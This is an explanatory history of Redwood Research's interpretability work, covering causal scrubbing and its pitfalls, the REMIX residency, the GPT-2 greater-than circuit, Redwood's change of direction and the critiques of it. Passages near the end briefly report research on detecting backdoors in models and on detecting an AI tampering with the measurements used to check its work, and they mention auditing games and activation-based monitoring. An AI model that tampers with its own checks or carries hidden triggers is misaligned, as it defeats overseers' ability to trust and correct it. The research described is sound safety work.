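The 35% result showed that induction heads use more information than the standard account describes. Much of the missing information is the transformed copy of the current token that many first-layer heads pass on. The gain from a three-token window fits an idea researchers had already discussed, that induction heads respond more strongly when a longer stretch of text matches.

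To explain the remaining gap, the team looked at three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in a passage, for example, one of these heads also attends to every earlier "Democratic". Leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact recovered 91% but explained little about them. The team then reasoned that a first-layer head sees only the tokens themselves, so attending to five copies of "Democratic" has the same effect as attending to one. Adding this to the hypothesis recovered 86%. The team preferred this version to the one that recovered 91% because it made a more specific claim.

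When the team described the first experiment to some of the researchers behind the standard account, they guessed the score roughly correctly. They evidently knew that the account was simplified, but nobody had measured how much.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

Under a hypothesis that every part of the network is important, nothing can be replaced, so the score is 100%. A score therefore means little without some idea of how specific the hypothesis is, and causal scrubbing does not measure that.

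Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they scored 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The method did well on this program. Swapping the first two digits correctly left the loss unchanged, and hypotheses with more of the order wrong had higher losses.

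Scheurer and colleagues then found a false hypothesis that passed the test. In their example, a program adds up several digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the final number does not matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random. This corrects the error in a quarter of cases and doubles it to 4 in another quarter. In the other half, it stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Errors can cancel like this whenever the model performs imperfectly, as language models always do. Scheurer and colleagues recommended checking the loss on individual inputs, which Redwood had also begun to do.

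Redwood used averages because a model's outputs contain noise, for instance from features that share neurons, and an explanation of why the model does well on the whole should not have to reproduce all of it. But averaging also made a mistake in Redwood's own work score better. When the team split head 2.1's input at each position into parts and drew each part from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%, although the hypothesis had become more specific. The separate draws had diluted the stray evidence that a string was unbalanced, and the team did not accept the higher score as legitimate.

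Redwood Research listed further limitations. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It cannot swap inputs that are only approximately equal on a continuous feature, or test a claim for which the dataset has no second example. It can also overrate a hypothesis that includes a rule of thumb but ignores the parts of the model that counteract it, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. On inputs where the rule gives the right answer, those parts only worsen the model's performance, so ignoring them makes the hypothesis look better.

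Different hypotheses can also score the same because they describe the same function. Scheurer and colleagues gave the example of a program that checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. For positive numbers, the hypothesis that it checks whether x₀ > x₁ passes perfectly, although the program never makes that comparison. Shlegeris replied that this depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. The hypothesis that a network sorts a list will pass whatever sorting method the network uses, but one that specifies the steps of quicksort will fail if the network uses mergesort.

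Researchers can also redraw G, which complicates this further. They may split a layer's output into the part they can predict and a remainder, then call the remainder unimportant, as the team did for the three heads in the last row of the table. This lets them test claims about part of an activation, but the score depends on how they make the split. In the discussion of *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, one participant argued that if completely arbitrary rewrites are allowed, a hypothesis no longer makes a precise claim about the original computation.

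Shlegeris later regretted describing the method as a test of hypotheses. He wished he had said that it computes one strong prediction of a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the model does. He also suggested an adversarial version, in which an opponent picks the permitted replacements that make the hypothesis look worst. One of the critics agreed that this should prevent the cancellations they had found. It would also correct the inflated 84%, since the opponent could require all the parts to come from the same string. Middling scores would still be hard to interpret. A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that he did not know whether such a score meant that an explanation was mostly right or nearly useless. He proposed judging explanations by their uses, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

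### Causal abstraction

Researchers at Stanford had been developing a similar approach, called causal abstraction, since about 2020, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* recounts. They also replace activations with activations from other inputs, but they make the same change in the interpretation and check that both outputs agree. In the example with A and B, they could run the network on (5, 0, 7) but give A the value it has when the first number is 2. The interpretation's output changes to "false", and the network's should too. Causal scrubbing never makes this replacement because it only makes changes that should have no effect, so it cannot detect when a node is wrongly marked as important in a hypothesis. A reader suggested testing for expected changes as well, but someone on Redwood's side replied that such changes might put the model in a state that never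 occurs on real data, so even a correct hypothesis could fail.

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared the two approaches with a third and found that each accepts some explanations that another rejects. Causal scrubbing is more lenient because it averages before comparing and makes only harmless replacements. It is stricter in one respect, because turning the graph into a tree lets it mix more inputs in a single run. Using a tree can also make the running time grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

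In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) included causal scrubbing in a general theory of interpretability methods. They class it as an ablation method, which tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a behavior. Unlike ordinary circuit tests, it replaces the values passed along every connection, including those inside the circuit. But it uses the interpretation only to choose the replacement inputs, so in their theory it reduces to a model with three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether scrubbing is on. That model accurately describes the final comparison but understates what the choice of inputs can reveal. For example, the hypotheses that scored 88% and 93% on parentheses named the same heads and differed only in what two of those heads compute.

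### Later use

A few people outside Redwood used causal scrubbing. A reply to Shlegeris's later review of the *Causal Scrubbing* post mentions its use in two solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles and in tests of a known explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic. The explanation held up well. All of these examples involved very small models. Shlegeris thought that others didn't use the method because it is annoying to implement, makes explanations look bad and answers a question that most of the field was not asking. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, supports the last point, since it found that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations.

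A current toolkit, documented in Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, still includes a script for causal scrubbing among other causal tests. No single method has replaced it. To find a circuit, researchers use ACDC, which causal scrubbing partly inspired, or its faster successors. To check a circuit, they can use faithfulness scores or the statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which assess the choice of components and connections but not what each one represents. Causal abstraction is the most developed alternative for testing claims about what a component represents.

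## The REMIX residency and why Redwood stopped

Redwood could use causal scrubbing as a standard for the work of many people at once, and it planned to try this over the winter. On October 27, 2022, Max Nadeau, Xander Davies, Shlegeris and Thomas invited applications to REMIX, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. By the end of the residency, Shlegeris had come to doubt that mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort.

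### What Redwood planned

Redwood Research expected 30 to 50 participants, most of them in Berkeley during December 2022, January 2023 or both. They would stay at least a month, and a few would arrive early and stay about two months to lead teams. Redwood would cover housing and travel and pay people for their time. Applicants needed some Python and linear algebra but no experience in interpretability, and Redwood especially wanted people who had done experiments in another science.

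The first week was for training, with programming in pairs as at MLAB. On Monday, participants would learn Redwood's software for reading and replacing a network's activations. They would then repeat Redwood's studies: induction heads on Tuesday, causal scrubbing of the same heads on Wednesday, the parenthesis classifier on Thursday and the IOI circuit on Friday. After that, small groups would each try to explain some behavior, probably of GPT-2 small, and criticize one another's findings. They could explore with any technique, but they had to run causal scrubbing on all serious research before submitting it for internal review. Redwood noted that causal scrubbing can reject explanations but not confirm them, but still expected it to make reviewing the large volume of research far more efficient.

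Redwood hoped to learn how far the IOI findings extended to other tasks and models. It also wanted practice at running a large joint project, in case alignment research someday needed a huge one. Shlegeris guessed that the research alone would be worth the money and probably the organizers' time. But he called REMIX "a pretty weird thing to do" and said the decision to run it depended partly on the value of training people.

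Much less is public about what happened. Redwood Research confirms on its page about the program that it ran for a month in the winter of 2022–23, but the page does not list the projects or give the number of participants. Redwood does not appear to have published a full report. Critics wrote a few months later that Redwood had brought in 30 to 50 junior people, but the announcement gave the same range, so the figure may not be a count of actual participants. The published work that can be tied to REMIX with confidence is ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues credited partly to the program, and a study of how GPT-2 small compares years.

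### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. Michael Hanna (University of Amsterdam) and Ollie Liu (University of Southern California) did the work as part of REMIX. Alexandre Variengien, from the IOI team, was an intern at Redwood.

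The team generated 10,000 sentences using 120 nouns for things that last a while, such as wars and pilgrimages. For a start year ending in *s*, they measured

probability difference = Σ_{y>s} p_y − Σ_{y≤s} p_y

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the two-digit ending *y*. The measure is 100% if all the probability goes to valid years and −100% if it all goes to invalid ones. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%. A model could score well by always answering 99, so the team also checked that the probabilities jump right after the start year. On average, the year after it got 6 percentage points more than the year before it.

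The team used path patching to find the circuit. The replacement sentences were the same except that the start year ended in 01. With these sentences, a component that normally favors years above 32 favors years above 01 instead. Many of those years are wrong, so the score drops if the model relies on that component.

The search found seven attention heads and the last four layers of neurons. At the end of the sentence, the heads attend to "32" and copy it to that position. Two of the layers then raise the scores of the years above 32. The final layer raises only about the first 50 of them, which in effect limits how long a predicted war can last.

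When the paths in the circuit received the real sentence and everything else received the 01 version, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. Swapping the two inputs changed the difference to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to years that were too early.

The IOI team had left the layers of neurons unexplained, and here those layers perform the central step. But the test compares two versions of a sentence that differ only in the start year, so it covers only how the model uses that year. The circuit can leave out whatever makes the model expect a two-digit number, because that works the same in both versions. Hanna and colleagues also found related tasks that activate the circuit, and placed the mechanism somewhere between memorization and real mathematical ability. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate interpretability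 research, includes the result among ten known findings to replicate.

### Looking under the streetlight

Hanna and colleagues had designed a simple task because GPT-2 small is bad at mathematics. Shlegeris had already warned about this kind of choice in the REMIX announcement. Redwood had picked IOI and its other behaviors because it expected them to be easy to explain. He called such work streetlight interpretability, after the fallacy of searching only where it is easiest to look. He suspected that tasks with a simple underlying rule were the exception, and that models mostly do well by using "huge piles of correlations and heuristics". If he was right, it was unclear how to apply the existing techniques to most model behavior, or even what an explanation of that behavior should look like.

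He did not conclude that Redwood should stop. He still found each new example useful, though he could imagine the benefit shrinking after another ten or so. He thought streetlight interpretability "still looks pretty good". In the same announcement, Redwood called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover.

Causal scrubbing made the problem harder to set aside. When Redwood used it to test explanations that its staff and others believed, the scores were poor, such as 35% for the standard account of induction heads. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall on their podcast that the results shook them, because they had thought they understood these models fairly well. Greenblatt came to feel that the published literature had misled them about how much anyone understood, though he allows that they may have read it carelessly. Careless reading may be part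 of the explanation, since some of the researchers behind the induction account had guessed its score roughly correctly.

### "Is" or "was"

Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how small language models decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". The choice matters for a relatively large part of a model's loss. It is also complicated, because almost anything in the preceding text can affect it. He never published most of this work, so the podcast is the main account of it.

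He worked with models of two to four layers and rewrote their calculations as a sum of terms. The first-order terms give the effect of each word by itself, the second-order terms give the additional effect of words in combination with one other word, and so on:

preference for "was" = Σ_i a(w_i) + Σ_{i,j} b(w_i, w_j) + …

Here w_i is the word at position *i*, and *a* and *b* stand for whatever the model has learned about single words and pairs. Greenblatt then read a huge amount of web text to see what the terms were doing. He got furthest with specially built models whose calculations are polynomials, which are easier to break up this way. The computation needed for higher-order terms grew quickly, since a passage of 100 words contains 10 billion ordered combinations of five. He says the team put too much effort into software to get around this when it could have moved on to something easier.

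He found many small heuristics. Some words made the model more likely to predict "is", slightly more so if they were capitalized, and another term partly offset that effect. Layers of neurons then made further adjustments. He could list many of these effects but found no compact way to describe them, and no way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model.

Greenblatt concluded that a true finding about a mechanism can easily mislead. If researchers strengthen a mechanism and the model's answer changes as they predicted, they have found part of how the model arrives at the answer, but many smaller mechanisms may together matter more. Unless the researchers measure how much of the behavior their mechanism accounts for, they will tend to report it as the explanation. Causal scrubbing had revealed the same gap in the induction account.

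The study is weaker evidence that such models have no simpler description, because Greenblatt may have broken them up in the wrong way. He says he doesn't know the right level of description, and Shlegeris has given a reason to doubt that one exists. In a cell, proteins are a useful unit because the parts of a protein are attached to one another, so they interact far more with each other than with anything else. A standard neural network has nothing that holds a group of activations together like this, so any description above the level of basic arithmetic might lose a lot. Greenblatt accepts that training could produce some structure that makes description easier, and that larger models may be better in some respects, though he doubts they are better overall.

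### The rethink

Shlegeris dates his change of mind to about December 2022. He spent a week's break in REMIX largely alone in the classroom where he had been lecturing, walking around and asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability made sense, and he grew more and more skeptical. Greenblatt recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. The October announcement partly fits both accounts. It includes Shlegeris's doubts, along with an early version of the "is" and "was" result, but also his judgment that the work was worth expanding. Both men were speaking years later, and neither gives a single date for the decision to stop.

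As part of the rethink, Redwood asked which safety problems could be solved only by looking inside a model. For nearly every problem it considered, it saw an easier approach than the detailed explanations it had been producing. Even when a method had to use a model's internal activations, the obvious first project did not require a person to understand them.

In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for settings where methods that use a model's internals should beat methods that use only its inputs and outputs. One project aimed to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) while the model was running. The team began with elaborate methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, and only later found that simple baselines did better. Simple methods also worked best in a project on detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.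 Shlegeris connects Redwood's insistence on good baselines with this period, but Greenblatt thinks it came slightly later.

These two projects show how hard it is to demonstrate an advantage from detailed explanations. Such explanations may still be useful, since Redwood tried only a few methods on weak models. Greenblatt sees the same pattern in auditing games at Anthropic, where researchers try to discover a problem that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model. In the games so far, noticing which features were active had been enough, and nobody needed to know how the model computed them.

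### Looking back

Shlegeris and Greenblatt now largely agree that Redwood should not have done interpretability. Shlegeris would rather have spent the time studying how AI development was likely to unfold and what safety measures it would require. He thinks Redwood is good at working out what to do when time and resources are short. Ambitious interpretability makes little use of that skill, he thinks, because if it succeeded completely, developers could simply check whether a model was plotting against them.

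Shlegeris thinks that if Redwood was going to study the insides of models anyway, it should have worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things, answering simple questions with simple methods, and reporting what it saw. Greenblatt puts more of the blame on inexperience. He thinks the team had poor instincts about when to give up on an idea and how to build a quick first version, and often developed a method before it had a question that needed it. He also wonders whether Redwood has since become too cautious about ambitious bets. Redwood's later research has mostly concerned other ways to reduce the risks from AI systems that may be misaligned.

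Temperament may have played a part too. Shlegeris contrasts Redwood's attitude with that of Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He says Nanda looks for projects that will show something good. Redwood had sincerely hoped to explain "is" and "was", and its staff were annoyed when they couldn't. Shlegeris still thinks interpretability is worthwhile for other reasons. Greenblatt complains that the field's goals, at least its public ones, have shifted a long way since people talked about turning whole models into readable code.

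### The critique of March 2023

While Redwood was changing direction, a group of anonymous critics published a long assessment of it. They counted just over $21 million in funding, about a third of which was for Constellation, the shared office that Redwood ran. They considered the research underwhelming for the money. They were impressed by the IOI paper but ranked it no higher than the best work of the time by independent researchers and PhD students. They also wrote that much of Redwood's research went unpublished, that burnout was common, and that about ten people had left, some of them laid off.

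They singled out REMIX as an example of expanding too early. They had gathered from conversations that many of its projects failed predictably because participants had too little guidance from experienced researchers. They also questioned whether the residency was justified even on optimistic assumptions, since Redwood did not intend to continue this line of research for more than another six months. In the discussion that followed, they estimated that 25 to 30% of Redwood's spending had gone into scaling up projects, such as REMIX, before Redwood had a research agenda it was confident in. They partly blamed a lack of senior machine learning researchers for two disruptive changes of direction.

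Outsiders cannot check the private conversations behind the claim about mentorship, and the critics did not say how many projects failed. The charge of hasty growth is better supported, because Thomas agreed with it. He called scaling up too quickly Redwood's most important error and said it had given some staff an unexpectedly bad experience. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, of Open Philanthropy, had warned him about it several times. He had worried that waiting until everything was clear would make Redwood learn more slowly and turn away people who could contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong. But he disagreed with the critics about the research, and considered causal scrubbing substantially more important than the IOI paper.

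Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood and was an author of the IOI paper, objected to how the critics judged failure. They had written that the failure of the adversarial training project was unsurprising, given how many others had failed at similar problems. Steinhardt replied that anyone can explain an ambitious project's outcome this way in hindsight, and that research is supposed to find ideas that work even though most people expect them to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but taken too long to notice that its approaches weren't working. The critics answered that they didn't object to the choice of problem either, only to how little Redwood had learned from earlier work. Shlegeris and Greenblatt now judge Redwood's interpretability work more harshly than the critics did, because they think the problem itself was the wrong one for Redwood.

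Barnes, who then ran ARC Evals (later METR), called Redwood's community building her biggest single source of hires. It had brought her three employees and two people on work trials. She disclosed that she was close friends with people at Redwood. Her count includes people from MLAB and REMIX and everyone who had applied to or worked at Redwood, so it doesn't show how many came through the residency.

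### Other teams' choices

Other interpretability teams reached similar conclusions later. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try simple methods first and measure progress on concrete tasks. Redwood had adopted much the same rules in 2023, but DeepMind's team kept interpretability as its specialty.

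On the podcast, Greenblatt worried that Anthropic was counting on interpretability more than the field's progress justified. Jack Lindsey later wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team would put less effort into explaining networks fully and more into safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were showing promise. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Greenblatt suggested a similar approach on the podcast, which was to train a decoder for a model's thoughts instead of reverse-engineering its mechanisms.

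Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal soon after DeepMind's announcement. He argued that understanding why a model behaves as it does helps people predict whether it will behave the same way in new situations, and that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Some of his evidence came from models that he and his colleagues had trained with most of their connections set to zero. Each part of such a model interacts with only a few others, a property that Shlegeris thought neural networks lacked. However, these models need much more computation to train to the same level of ability, and the models that companies deploy are not built this way.
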